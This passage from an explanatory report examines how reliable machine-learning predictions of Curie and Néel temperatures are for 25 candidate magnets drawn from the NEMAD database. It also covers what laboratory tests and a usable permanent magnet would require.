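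The average error also covers only compounds with a reported Curie temperature, so it excludes mistakes like the one for Sr₆Co₅O₁₅, which is really an antiferromagnet. For a candidate predicted at 900 K, the risk that it isn't a ferromagnet is probably bigger than the risk from an error in the temperature.

Many of the predictions for the antiferromagnetic candidates may be close to the 100 K cutoff. The revised version reports an average error of 38 K for Néel temperatures, and in the first version seven of the nine examples had XGBoost predictions less than 38 K above the cutoff. Errors are probably smaller than average at such low temperatures, but several of those seven could still have true Néel temperatures below 100 K.

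### Why the highest predictions tend to be too high

A list of the highest predictions will usually contain too many overestimates, even if the model is right on average. A prediction can be high because the true value is high or because the error is positive, and choosing the highest predictions selects for both. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem for decisions in general.

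*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a paper on language models that help improve themselves, includes a calculation that also applies to magnets. Suppose a compound has a true Curie temperature of 400 K, and predictions for it have bell-shaped errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of 100 K. About 16% of the predictions will exceed 500 K, and those will average 553 K. If the compound gets onto the list, its listed temperature will therefore be about 150 K too high on average, even though the model is unbiased for this compound.

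The problem gets worse when compounds below the threshold greatly outnumber those above it. Suppose a search covers 400 compounds with a Curie temperature of 420 K and 40 at 580 K. In each group, the model's prediction is 100 K too high for a fifth of the compounds, 100 K too low for another fifth, and exactly right for the rest. Its average error is 40 K, lower than the New Hampshire team's. But 80 of the cooler compounds get a prediction of 520 K and pass, along with 32 of the hotter ones. So 71% of the compounds on the list have Curie temperatures below the threshold.

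These numbers are invented, and the real models have some protection because their training pulls uncertain predictions towards the average for similar compounds. If the compounds in the search had the same mix of temperatures as the training data, a prediction of 520 K would be about right on average. However, their temperatures seem to have been lower than those in the team's balanced dataset. Only about 10% of the ferromagnets in the first version's search had predictions above 500 K from both models, whereas about 32% of the balanced dataset had measured Curie temperatures above 600 K.

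The cobalt-based Heusler compounds in the first version's list fit this pattern. For the eight with published Curie temperatures, XGBoost's predictions were 64 K too high on average. For the six of these that are actually above 500 K, the predictions were 11 K too low on average. XGBoost overestimated the other two, Co₂NbAl and Co₂TaAl, by 226 and 349 K, which accounts for the entire excess.

Researchers can guard against prediction errors by requiring a margin, as Burganova and colleagues did by penalizing candidates on which their models disagreed. Mahata and Priefer required each alloy's whole 90% prediction range to meet their limits on Curie temperature and coercivity. Among 20,000 possible alloys, 11 had a predicted Curie temperature above 1,000 K and a low enough predicted coercivity, but none passed when the ranges were included. When they lowered the temperature limit to 500 K, 899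 passed. With a 500 K threshold, researchers can therefore require a wide margin and still find many candidates.

### What agreement between models is worth

The New Hampshire team relied on its two-model rule to guard against errors. In *Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks*, Wager, Moustafa and colleagues (2026) tested whether agreement between models reliably indicates accuracy, using the measured Curie temperatures that Nelson and Sanvito had compiled. One of their methods trained many random forests on different samples of the data and used the spread of the forests' predictions to estimate the error. The spread averaged 45 K, but the root mean square error was 125 K. Ranges based on the spread missed their stated coverage by an average of 25 percentage points, so a range that should contain 80% of the true values might contain only 55%.

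The spread was still useful for ranking predictions by their likely error. When Wager and colleagues discarded the predictions on which the forests disagreed most, the average error of the rest fell faster than with either of the other two methods they tried. Close agreement therefore suggests that a prediction is more accurate than most, but the spread greatly underestimates its error.

Their results also suggest why. They trained a neural network to estimate its own uncertainty. Gaps in what the network had learned contributed about 36 K, and scatter in the data that the inputs couldn't explain contributed 117 K. Disagreement between models mostly reveals the gaps. If two compounds have nearly the same formula but very different Curie temperatures, several models can all predict the same wrong value in between.

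Agreement between the models would have been a poor guide for at least two of the examples in the first version. Their predictions were much closer together for BaFe₂O₄, which may well not be a ferromagnet, than for Co₂MnSi, which is one.

### Results on less familiar data

The 56 K error comes from a test on randomly chosen compounds, which is easier than a real search. *Citrine Informatics* (2026), a paper about a commercial platform for materials design, explains that scientists tend to measure many small variations on a few successful materials. A random split puts some of these variations in the training set and others in the test set. A model trained on La₀.₇Sr₀.₃MnO₃ can do well on La₀.₆₇Sr₀.₃₃MnO₃ even if it has learned little about magnetism.

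Mahata and Priefer measured an extreme form of this effect, in which the same composition appears in both the training and test data. In one random split of their data, 150 of the 343 test records had the same composition as a training record. The model had an R² of 0.71 and an average error of 93 K. They then made 20 new splits that kept all records of a composition together. The average R² fell to 0.60 and the average error rose to 114 K. The R² for individual splits ranged from 0.47 to 0.74, and a separate reference split gave only 0.33, so a single test on a dataset of this size can be misleading. The average error of 114 K was still about half the 231 K that would have come from predicting the training average for every compound.

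It would be wrong to replace the New Hampshire team's 56 K with 114 K, because Mahata and Priefer had only 1,736 records, about a seventh of the number of ferromagnets in the first version. The New Hampshire team had also reduced its data to distinct compositions before training, which should have removed most exact repeats. Near-repeats would still have remained, as they did in Mahata and Priefer's stricter splits.

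Holding out whole groups of similar materials is a harder test. Mahata and Priefer cite a study of superconductors in which this reduced R² from 0.87 to 0.30. Burganova and colleagues ran a similar, smaller test of their NEMAD models by separating out the 4% to 5% of test compounds least like the training data. For the Néel temperature, the average error was 69 K for these compounds and 43 K for the others, and R² was 0.12 compared with 0.77. For the Curie–Weiss temperature, R² was also lower for the unfamiliar compounds, but their average error was smaller, at 50 K compared with 60 K. Each unfamiliar group contained only a few dozen compounds, so neither result is precise.

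Ajaib and colleagues tested a model trained on the first version of NEMAD against an outside dataset. On held-out NEMAD compounds, the model had an R² of 0.87, the same as the New Hampshire team's revised model, and an average error of 51 or 54 K (their table and text differ). On the outside data, R² fell to about 0.71 and the average error rose to about 91 K. Some of the increase may come from mistakes in the outside dataset. But Ajaib and colleagues don't describe removing compounds that were also in NEMAD, so the error for compounds not in NEMAD could be larger than 91 K.

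They also sorted the NEMAD compounds into four groups by composition and trained a separate model on each:

| Group | Materials | R² | Average error (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounds of iron, cobalt and rare earths | 4,744 | 0.80 | 87 |
| Manganese and nickel alloys, including Heusler-like ones | 2,730 | 0.73 | 89 |
| Oxides | 4,826 | 0.58 | 100 |
| Carbon-rich and phosphorus-rich compounds | 760 | 0.38 | 139 |

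Ajaib and colleagues attribute the weak result for oxides to superexchange, strong repulsion between electrons and crystal distortions, none of which a chemical formula describes well. But the predictions for oxides are better than the low R² implies. Their average error is only 13 K larger than the first group's, which suggests that R² is lower partly because the oxides' Curie temperatures vary less. The carbon-rich group is worse on both measures. It is small, and its compounds often have complicated bonding and magnetic moments that don't all lie along one line.

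The errors in the table are surprisingly large. The first two groups have errors of 87 and 89 K separately, but 54 K when Ajaib and colleagues combined them. Less training data for each model would explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it, and the paper gives no other reason. The order of the groups is therefore more reliable than the exact figures.

Some of the error in all these tests comes from the measurements. The median gap between records of the same composition in Mahata and Priefer's data is 42 K. If a composition has two records that far apart, any single prediction will be off by at least 21 K on average, more than a third of the New Hampshire team's 56 K error. Extraction mistakes add to the error. *Predicting the Curie Temperature of Magnetic Materials with Machine Learning* reports an R² of 0.87 with hand-checked data and 0.66 with the automatically extracted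 Cambridge data from 2018.

The exponential formula can show what these larger errors would mean for a candidate. The table gives the chance that a ferromagnet's true Curie temperature is below 500 K:

| Average error | Predicted 520 K | Predicted 650 K | Predicted 900 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 K (New Hampshire team, revised version) | 35% | 3% | 0.04% |
| 91 K (Ajaib and colleagues, outside data) | 40% | 10% | 0.6% |
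| 114 K (Mahata and Priefer, compositions kept together) | 42% | 13% | 1.5% |
| 139 K (Ajaib and colleagues, carbon-rich group) | 43% | 17% | 3% |

The choice of error makes little difference at 520 K, where the outcome is very uncertain anyway, but at 650 K it raises the risk from 3% to as much as 17%. Nine of the first version's 22 ferromagnetic examples had XGBoost predictions between 600 and 700 K. The true risks are probably higher throughout the table, because the formula leaves out both the bias from selecting high predictions and the unusually large errors.

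### Whether crystal structures would help

Schoener and colleagues got much smaller errors by giving their model the positions of the atoms. They used a graph neural network, which represents each atom in a crystal as a point and joins nearby atoms with lines that record the distances between them. The network repeatedly updates its description of each atom using those of its neighbours, then averages the descriptions of all the atoms to predict a temperature.

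| Data | Entries with Curie temperatures | Average Curie error (K) | Average Néel error (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEMAD, no atomic positions | — | 56 | 38 |
| Structures matched by formula | 8,213 | 44.7 | 28.9 |
| Structures matched by formula and space group | 3,821 | 37.3 | 22.6 |

The smallest Curie temperature error is a third lower than the New Hampshire team's, and the share of compounds that the models put in the right magnetic class rose from 90% to 95%. But the models were not all tested on the same compounds. The first row of the table repeats the New Hampshire team's published figures for its own, broader data, while the other rows cover only compounds with an entry in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database. These compounds are probably better studied than the rest of NEMAD, and their recorded temperatures may be more reliable, so some of the improvement could come from an easier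 test.

Repeated data could also have improved the model's test results. Several measured structures can match the same NEMAD entry, so nearly identical crystals with the same temperature may have ended up in both the training and test sets. Schoener and colleagues describe a split of 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, but don't mention keeping such crystals in the same set.

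The researchers tested their models on the hand-compiled database MAGNDATA, but only for Néel temperatures, because most of its materials are antiferromagnets. They report a median error there similar to the average error in their original test. This is encouraging, but a few very large errors raise an average much more than a median, so the comparison makes the MAGNDATA result look somewhat better than it was.

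Burganova and colleagues, by contrast, saw no such benefit from structural information. This can't be only because they weren't predicting Curie temperatures, since Schoener and colleagues' errors also fell sharply for Néel temperatures. The form of the information may matter more. Burganova and colleagues gave a tree-based model structural features along with many other numerical inputs, while the graph network used the distances between atoms directly.

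There are physical reasons to expect the improvement that Schoener and colleagues report, but measuring how much of it is real would require training a formula-only model and a graph network on the same compounds, with the same split and with related crystals kept on the same side of it. The Materials Project already has structures for the 25 candidates, so a trained graph network could produce a second set of predicted temperatures with little computation.

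### Which candidates deserve more confidence

Mahata and Priefer's 90% range gives a rough but useful cutoff of 777 K, the lowest prediction for which the whole range is above 500 K. In the first version, nine of the 22 ferromagnetic examples had an XGBoost prediction that high. Four of them, Co₂FeAl, Co₂MnSi, Co₂MnGe and Co₂MnSn, are known to have Curie temperatures above 800 K. The cutoff would have removed all three known failures, Co₂NbAl, Co₂TaAl and Sr₆Co₅O₁₅. It would also have removed Co₂MnAl and Co₂MnGa, which are ferromagnets with Curie temperatures just below 700 K, but losing a few good candidates is acceptable if each candidate takes weeks to make and measure.

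A high predicted temperature isn't enough. AlFe₃C would have passed with a prediction of 784 K, but it probably belongs to the carbon-rich group, for which Ajaib and colleagues had their worst results. An oxide with the same prediction would also deserve less trust than a metallic alloy, mainly because its magnetic moments are more likely to oppose each other.

The safest candidates among the 25 would be metallic compounds rich in iron or cobalt, with predicted Curie temperatures of about 800 K or more and close relatives whose measured Curie temperatures are high. Even for these, the models give much stronger evidence that the compound stays ferromagnetic above 500 K than they do for its exact Curie temperature. A compound predicted at 900 K could easily have a Curie temperature of 750 K.

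Candidates predicted just above 500 K deserve the least confidence, whatever their composition. Predictions of 600 to 750 K for metallic compounds are reasonably credible if related compounds are strong magnets, but the failures of Co₂NbAl and Co₂TaAl show that substituting one element can make a large difference. For compounds unlike anything in NEMAD, the average error of 56 K gives very little indication of how accurate the prediction is.

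## What laboratory tests and a usable permanent magnet would require

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published report of anyone making one of the 25 candidates to test its predicted Curie temperature. Itani and colleagues encouraged other groups to test the candidates in the first version of their paper. Neither their poster nor the November 2025 release by Potier mentions a sample, a measurement or a plan for either. Later studies that used NEMAD, including the one by Schoener and colleagues, trained new models or ran calculations.

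A proper test needs a nearly pure sample with a confirmed crystal structure. Otherwise a researcher can measure a Curie temperature accurately and assign it to the wrong compound.

### Making the compound

In *Data-driven design of a new class of rare-earth free permanent magnets* (2021), Vishina, Hedlund and colleagues at Uppsala University in Sweden used DFT to search for magnets. They calculated a Curie temperature of 700 K for Co₃Mn₂Ge and then made the compound.

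They melted cobalt, manganese and germanium together in an induction furnace filled with argon to keep the metals from oxidizing. They sealed the ingots in evacuated quartz tubes and held them at 1073 K (800 °C) for 14 days so the atoms had time to settle into a regular crystal. They then dropped the samples into water, because slow cooling might have let the crystal change again.

The first attempts produced a mixture that included Co₂MnGe, a Heusler compound made of the same three elements. The team used an electron microscope to measure the composition of the grains of the target compound, and found slightly more cobalt and less germanium than the formula implies. A new batch with that composition was 95.4% target compound by weight. The rest was a cobalt-manganese alloy that isn't ferromagnetic, so it hardly affected the magnetic measurements.

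The New Hampshire team screened compounds that are stable by calculation, but the calculations are for absolute zero, so a candidate could still decompose in a hot furnace. The calculations also don't show how to make the compound. The team that made Co₂MnTi had stability calculations too, and R&D World, a trade magazine, reports that the team took years to succeed in two of four attempts.

Some of the 25 should be easier to make, since many Materials Project entries describe crystals that someone has already made. Others may need a method other than melting, which wouldn't work for a nitride such as Fe₃RhN, one of the first version's examples, because the nitrogen would escape. Chemists usually make iron nitrides by heating the metal in ammonia gas.

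### Checking the structure with X-rays

The regularly spaced layers of atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays strongly at certain angles, and each crystal structure produces its own pattern of peaks. Researchers compare the measured pattern with the one they expect from the compound. Peaks that don't match come from something else in the sample.

The powder pattern of Co₃Mn₂Ge agreed well with an earlier study of the compound, but the atoms were not arranged as they were in the DFT calculation. Vishina and colleagues tested three arrangements against data from a single crystal. The mismatch between model and data was 4.3% with every element in its own positions and 1.0% when cobalt and germanium were allowed to mix. In the model with mixing, cobalt occupied 74% of one set of positions that should have held only germanium.

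In the calculations, the ordered arrangement was more stable at the furnace temperature, so either the calculations were inaccurate or two weeks was too short for the atoms to become ordered. The sample had the right framework and nearly the right formula, but it wasn't quite the calculated material.

This kind of disorder would affect the 25 candidates differently. The models that predict temperature from the formula alone would give the same value whether or not the atoms mix. But the magnetic label in the Materials Project is for a perfectly ordered crystal, so if the atoms in a real sample mix, one of the two checks on the candidate's magnetic type was for a somewhat different material.

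### Measuring magnetization against temperature

To find a Curie temperature, researchers heat a sample in a weak magnetic field and record its magnetization, which falls steeply near that temperature. Vishina and colleagues heated their sample to 900 K at 3 K per minute, then measured it again as it cooled. The second measurement is a useful precaution because a sample that has reacted or decomposed will usually follow a different curve during cooling.

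| Co₃Mn₂Ge | Calculated | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Curie temperature | 700 K | 359 K |
| Magnetization | 1.71 T | 0.86 T (at 10 K) |
| Anisotropy constant | 1.44 MJ/m³ | 1.18 MJ/m³ (at 10 K) |

The compound was a ferromagnet, as predicted, but its Curie temperature was only about half the calculated value. Vishina and colleagues attribute the weaker magnetism mainly to the mixing of cobalt and germanium. In a weak field, they also saw the magnetization drop at temperatures below about 175 K. They traced this to a change in the moments' preferred direction, so a drop in a magnetization curve doesn't always mark a Curie temperature.

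*Large Improvement of Thermoelectric Performance by Magnetism in Co‐Based Full‐Heusler Alloys* describes the same routine for Co₂NbAl, one of the first version's known failures. The X-ray pattern had no impurity peaks, and the Curie temperature was 393 K, close to the older value of 383 K.

### How an impurity can imitate a high Curie temperature

A magnetometer measures the total magnetization of everything in the sample. Suppose a candidate has a Curie temperature of 300 K, but 1% of the sample's volume is unreacted iron. At 500 K the candidate is no longer ferromagnetic, but in a strong enough field the iron still gives the whole sample an average magnetization of about 0.02 T, which a magnetometer can easily detect. The signal lasts until 1043 K, the Curie temperature of iron, and a careless researcher could report this as the Curie temperature of the new compound.

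An ordinary X-ray measurement could miss 1% of iron, so a clean pattern doesn't rule out iron contamination. The size of the magnetic signal is a better clue. A magnetization curve with a large drop at 300 K and a faint tail ending at 1043 K almost certainly comes from two materials. Researchers can also compare the magnetization with the value expected if the whole sample were ferromagnetic.

Leftover cobalt would cause the same problem up to 1388 K, and most of the first version's ferromagnetic examples contain cobalt. Other compounds can be just as misleading. Co₂MnGe has a Curie temperature of 905 K, so if Vishina and colleagues had relied on their early, impure samples, they might have concluded that Co₃Mn₂Ge was even better than predicted.

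A mistake of this kind would be especially easy to make with BaFe₂O₄, for which the models predicted a Curie temperature of about 660 K. Barium ferrite contains the same three elements and has a Curie temperature a little above 700 K. A small amount of it in a sample of antiferromagnetic BaFe₂O₄ could make the prediction look correct.

### When neutrons are necessary

Neutrons have a magnetic moment, so they scatter from the moments of atoms as well as from the nuclei. A neutron diffraction pattern therefore depends on which way the atoms' moments point. In many antiferromagnets, the pattern of moments repeats over a longer distance than the pattern of atoms, which produces extra peaks that disappear at the Néel temperature. In a ferromagnet, the moments strengthen some of the existing peaks.

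This also helps with impurities, because iron and the candidate have peaks at different angles. Researchers can therefore tell which of them is magnetic at a given temperature, as long as the sample contains enough of each to detect.

Neutron experiments require a reactor or a large accelerator, and researchers usually have to apply for time on one, so it would make little sense to start with them for all 25 candidates. A magnetometer would be enough to reject a compound like Sr₆Co₅O₁₅. Neutrons are more useful when a pure sample has some magnetization, but less than parallel moments would produce. Such a sample could be a ferrimagnet or an antiferromagnet whose moments are slightly tilted.

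### Earlier predictions that reached the laboratory

Researchers at the University of California, Davis, have already used a database to find new ferromagnets. They compiled the Curie and Néel temperatures of cobalt compounds and looked for crystal structures in which every compound with known magnetism was a ferromagnet. Then they picked compounds with the same structures that nobody had tested magnetically. Ames Lab's *Discovery of new high Curie temperature ferromagnets from database analysis* (2021) reports two new ferromagnets from this search, TaCo₂Ga with a Curie temperature of 300 K and La₆Co₁₃Bi with one of 550 K.

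La₆Co₁₃Bi and TaCo₂Ga both turned out to be ferromagnets, but only La₆Co₁₃Bi would pass the New Hampshire team's 500 K threshold. TaCo₂Ga is Co₂TaAl with gallium in place of aluminium, and the two have similar Curie temperatures. The first version's models greatly overestimated that of Co₂TaAl, which is 260 K.

Researchers at Ames National Laboratory trained a model on measured Curie temperatures and physical calculations, then tried it on compounds of cerium, zirconium and iron. Andriy Palasyuk and Tyler Del Rose made and measured the alloys. Ames Lab reports that the model predicted their Curie temperatures successfully, though its announcement gives no figures. This is the closest precedent in method to the New Hampshire work, but the Ames group tested one family of alloys that its own specialists had chosen, and the 25 candidates may be much more varied.

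*Accelerated discovery of new magnets in the Heusler alloy family* (Sanvito, Oses and colleagues, 2017) describes the search that produced Co₂MnTi. Of 36,540 possible Heusler compounds, calculations showed 248 to be stable, and only 20 of those were magnetic. The predicted Curie temperature was off by only 2 K for Co₂MnTi, but by 341 K for Co₃Mn₂Ge.

These cases are too few, and the methods too different, to give a success rate for the 25 compounds. They are also a biased sample, since laboratories may never publish disappointing results. But they show that screening can find real ferromagnets, and that a predicted Curie temperature is much less certain than a prediction of ferromagnetism.

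### Magnetization, anisotropy and coercivity

Even if tests confirmed that all 25 compounds are ferromagnets with high Curie temperatures, they might not make good permanent magnets. Pure iron is also a ferromagnet with a high Curie temperature, but it makes a poor permanent magnet because it loses most of its magnetization when the external field is removed.

Magnetization is the total magnetic moment per unit of volume. Physicists often multiply it by the constant μ₀ and give the result in teslas, as in the table above. The saturation magnetization, Mₛ, is the magnetization when all the moments line up, and it limits how strong a magnet can be.

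Anisotropy is the tendency of the magnetic moments in a crystal to point along certain directions. The anisotropy constant K₁ measures the energy needed to turn them away from their preferred direction. A permanent magnet needs uniaxial anisotropy, in which the moments align along a single axis and resist turning away from it.

Coercivity is the reverse field that removes a material's magnetization. *Permanent Magnets Based on Hard Ferrite Ceramics* (2023) classifies materials with a coercivity below 10 kA/m as soft and those above 400 kA/m as hard, meaning suitable for permanent magnets.

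The Curie temperature depends mainly on exchange, which has almost no effect on the direction in which the aligned moments point. If all the moments in a crystal turn together, they stay parallel and the exchange energy doesn't change. A material with a very high Curie temperature can therefore still reverse its magnetization in a weak field.

In *Beyond Stoner–Wohlfarth*, Holt, Winkler and colleagues (2026) simulated more than 12,000 imaginary magnetic materials as cubes 50 nanometres wide, varying the magnetization, anisotropy and exchange strength. They could accurately recover the magnetization and anisotropy from each cube's performance as a magnet, but not the exchange strength, because it had too little effect on that performance. In a real magnet, exchange also matters indirectly, because stronger exchange raises the Curie temperature, which helps the magnet keep its magnetization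 and anisotropy when hot.

### The hardness parameter

A magnet produces a field that acts against its own magnetization. The energy involved grows with the square of Mₛ, so a strongly magnetized material needs more anisotropy to stay magnetized. The hardness parameter κ (kappa) compares the two:

κ = √(K₁ / μ₀Mₛ²)

For Nd₂Fe₁₄B, K₁ is about 4.9 MJ/m³ and the magnetization μ₀Mₛ is about 1.61 T. The quantity μ₀Mₛ² is the square of 1.61 T divided by μ₀, or about 2.06 MJ/m³, so

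κ = √(4.9 / 2.06) ≈ 1.54

The master's thesis *Ab Initio Magnetic Properties of Rare-Earth Lean Nd-based Hard Magnets* (2023) gives the same value. It classifies materials with κ above 1 as hard, those between 0.1 and 1 as semi-hard, and those below 0.1 as soft.

Co₂MnSi, the best-known cubic compound among the first version's examples, does much worse. Its moment of 5 Bohr magnetons per formula unit corresponds to a magnetization of about 1.29 T, which makes μ₀Mₛ² about 1.32 MJ/m³. Suppose its anisotropy constant is the same as that of iron, which is also cubic, at about 0.05 MJ/m³. Then

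κ = √(0.05 / 1.32) ≈ 0.19

To reach a κ of 1, Co₂MnSi would need about 26 times as much anisotropy as iron.

| Material | Curie temperature (K) | μ₀Mₛ (T) | K₁ (MJ/m³) | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nd₂Fe₁₄B | 585 | 1.61 | 4.9 | 1.54 |
| Cobalt (hexagonal) | 1388 | 1.81 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Co₂MnSi (cubic) | 985 | 1.29 | 0.05 (assumed) | 0.19 |
| Iron (cubic) | 1043 | 2.15 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

*Accelerated discovery and design of Fe-Co-Zr magnets with tunable magnetic anisotropy* (Xia, Moraru and colleagues, 2025) gives the magnetizations of iron and cobalt and the anisotropy of cobalt. Nd₂Fe₁₄B has by far the lowest Curie temperature in the table and is the only one of the four with a κ above 1.

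The physical limit for a single perfect grain is lower than the rule of thumb of κ = 1. Holt and colleagues explain that a uniformly magnetized sphere can hold its magnetization if κ is above about 0.41. In their simulations, every cube above that value behaved as a hard magnet, as did 385 cubes below it. But commercial magnets contain many imperfect grains, and manufacturers need to make them in flat or thin shapes that demagnetize easily. *Micromagnetics of rare-earth efficient permanent magnets* (2019) therefore describes κ > 1 as the practical rule for a material that works in any shape.

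A high κ can also come from weak magnetization. Vishina and colleagues calculated a κ of 0.79 for Co₃Mn₂Ge but measured 1.42. The anisotropy was lower than predicted, and the measured κ was higher only because the magnetization was half the predicted value. With the measured anisotropy and the predicted magnetization, κ would have been 0.71.

The loss is clearer in the maximum energy product, a standard measure of a magnet's strength, which cannot exceed μ₀Mₛ²/4. For Co₃Mn₂Ge, this limit is about 580 kJ/m³ with the calculated magnetization, but 147 kJ/m³ with the magnetization measured at 10 K and 72 kJ/m³ with the 0.60 T measured at 300 K. For Nd₂Fe₁₄B, it is about 515 kJ/m³.

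### Why cubic compounds are a poor place to look

The three main axes of a cubic crystal are equivalent, so if the magnetic moments align easily along one, they align equally easily along the other two. Symmetry cancels the largest contributions to the anisotropy and leaves only small ones, so the magnetization can turn from one easy direction to another without much resistance. Xia and colleagues give this as the reason iron-cobalt alloys make weak permanent magnets despite their strong magnetization.

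Vishina and colleagues therefore excluded cubic compounds early. They began with about 1,000 materials and found about 45 with enough magnetization. Removing the cubic compounds, the known permanent magnets, the materials known not to be ferromagnetic and those with weak or unsuitable anisotropy left five. Further calculations suggested that only Co₃Mn₂Ge was a ferromagnet.

The same rule would have removed the first version's six known successes, which are all cubic Heusler compounds. Some Heusler compounds stretch along one axis and stop being cubic, so a Heusler formula doesn't completely rule out a permanent magnet. But the first version's search didn't check for this stretching. If the revised search didn't either, many of the 25 may well be cubic too.

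Checking which candidates are cubic would take minutes, since the Materials Project lists every compound's symmetry. For those that aren't, researchers could calculate the anisotropy with DFT before making any samples. Schoener and colleagues warn that large automated DFT searches don't calculate anisotropy reliably, so these calculations would need care. For Co₃Mn₂Ge, at least, DFT predicted the anisotropy far better than the Curie temperature.

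### From a compound to a magnet

A usable permanent magnet needs high coercivity as well as strong magnetization and high anisotropy. The anisotropy field, 2K₁/μ₀Mₛ, is the highest coercivity a compound could reach if all its moments turned together. It is about 6,100 kA/m for Nd₂Fe₁₄B, but commercial neodymium magnets typically have less than half that coercivity because reversal starts at defects and grain edges and spreads from there. For iron, the limit is about 47 kA/m, so processing could not raise the coercivity of a plain block of iron to the 400 kA/m of a hard magnet.

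Manufacturers approach this limit by controlling the size, direction and boundaries of the grains, which can take years even for a well-known compound. Ames Lab's *Improving rare-earth-free magnets through microstructure engineering* describes a new way to make magnets from manganese and bismuth. The improvement came from the grain structure, and the researchers also had to show that the process could work on a larger scale.

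Coercivity is therefore hard to predict from a chemical formula. The NEMAD data that Mahata and Priefer used for their coercivity model did not include heat treatment, grain structure or measurement temperature.

### Electric vehicles and rare earths

The search selected the 25 candidates only for magnetic type and Curie temperature. The Uppsala group's requirements for a high-performance permanent magnet also include a magnetization above 1 T, a uniaxial anisotropy above 1 MJ/m³ and a κ above 1. In Potier's release, Itani says that faster discovery of sustainable magnetic materials could reduce dependence on rare earths and lower the cost of electric vehicles. That is a reasonable hope for the field, but the 25 candidates are weak evidence for it.

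Rare earths are used in magnets largely for the magnetic anisotropy they provide. In Nd₂Fe₁₄B, iron supplies most of the magnetization, and neodymium keeps it pointing in one direction. An iron or cobalt compound with a high Curie temperature can do what iron already does well, but replacing neodymium is harder. Researchers have been looking for permanent magnets without rare earths for more than 20 years, according to Ames Lab.

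The 500 K threshold is also low for a magnet in a car motor. AMBER, an Irish materials research centre that helped discover Co₂MnTi, puts the temperature of a hybrid car's motor at about 200 °C (473 K) and advises that a magnet's Curie temperature should be well above that. In the simplest mean-field model, a magnet with a Curie temperature of 500 K would have only about 40% of its full magnetization at 473 K. Its energy product would be less than a sixth of its value near absolute zero, and its anisotropy would also be lower. A candidate with a Curie temperature of 800 or 900 K would avoid this problem.

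The team has a stronger case for the usefulness of its database than for its list of candidates. In the first version of the paper, Itani and colleagues note that NEMAD contains many compounds without rare earths and suggest adapting their method to predict magnetization and coercivity. Magnetization seems the more promising target because it depends less on how the sample was made. A model that predicted it well could rule out many weak magnets with very little computation.

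The main gap is anisotropy, which the first version of NEMAD has no column for, although Itani and colleagues list it among the things a researcher needs to know about a permanent magnet. A model may also have difficulty learning it from chemical formulas. In calculations by Xia and colleagues, replacing one iron atom with cobalt in each formula unit of Fe₆Co₁₇Zr₆ raised the anisotropy constant from 0.60 to 1.11 MJ/m³ and κ from about 0.85 to 1.17. The two compounds contain almost the same proportions of elements, so a model like the New Hampshire team's would have nearly identical inputs for both.

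In the release, Zang says he is optimistic that the database and improving AI will make alternatives to today's permanent magnets achievable. NEMAD could plausibly serve as an early filter before anisotropy calculations and laboratory work. Other groups are already combining these steps. Ames Lab's *AI-powered hunt for stronger magnets* describes a $2.7 million project in which one team screens compounds with machine learning and another makes and tests the best of them. The New Hampshire candidates still need a laboratory to make and test them.
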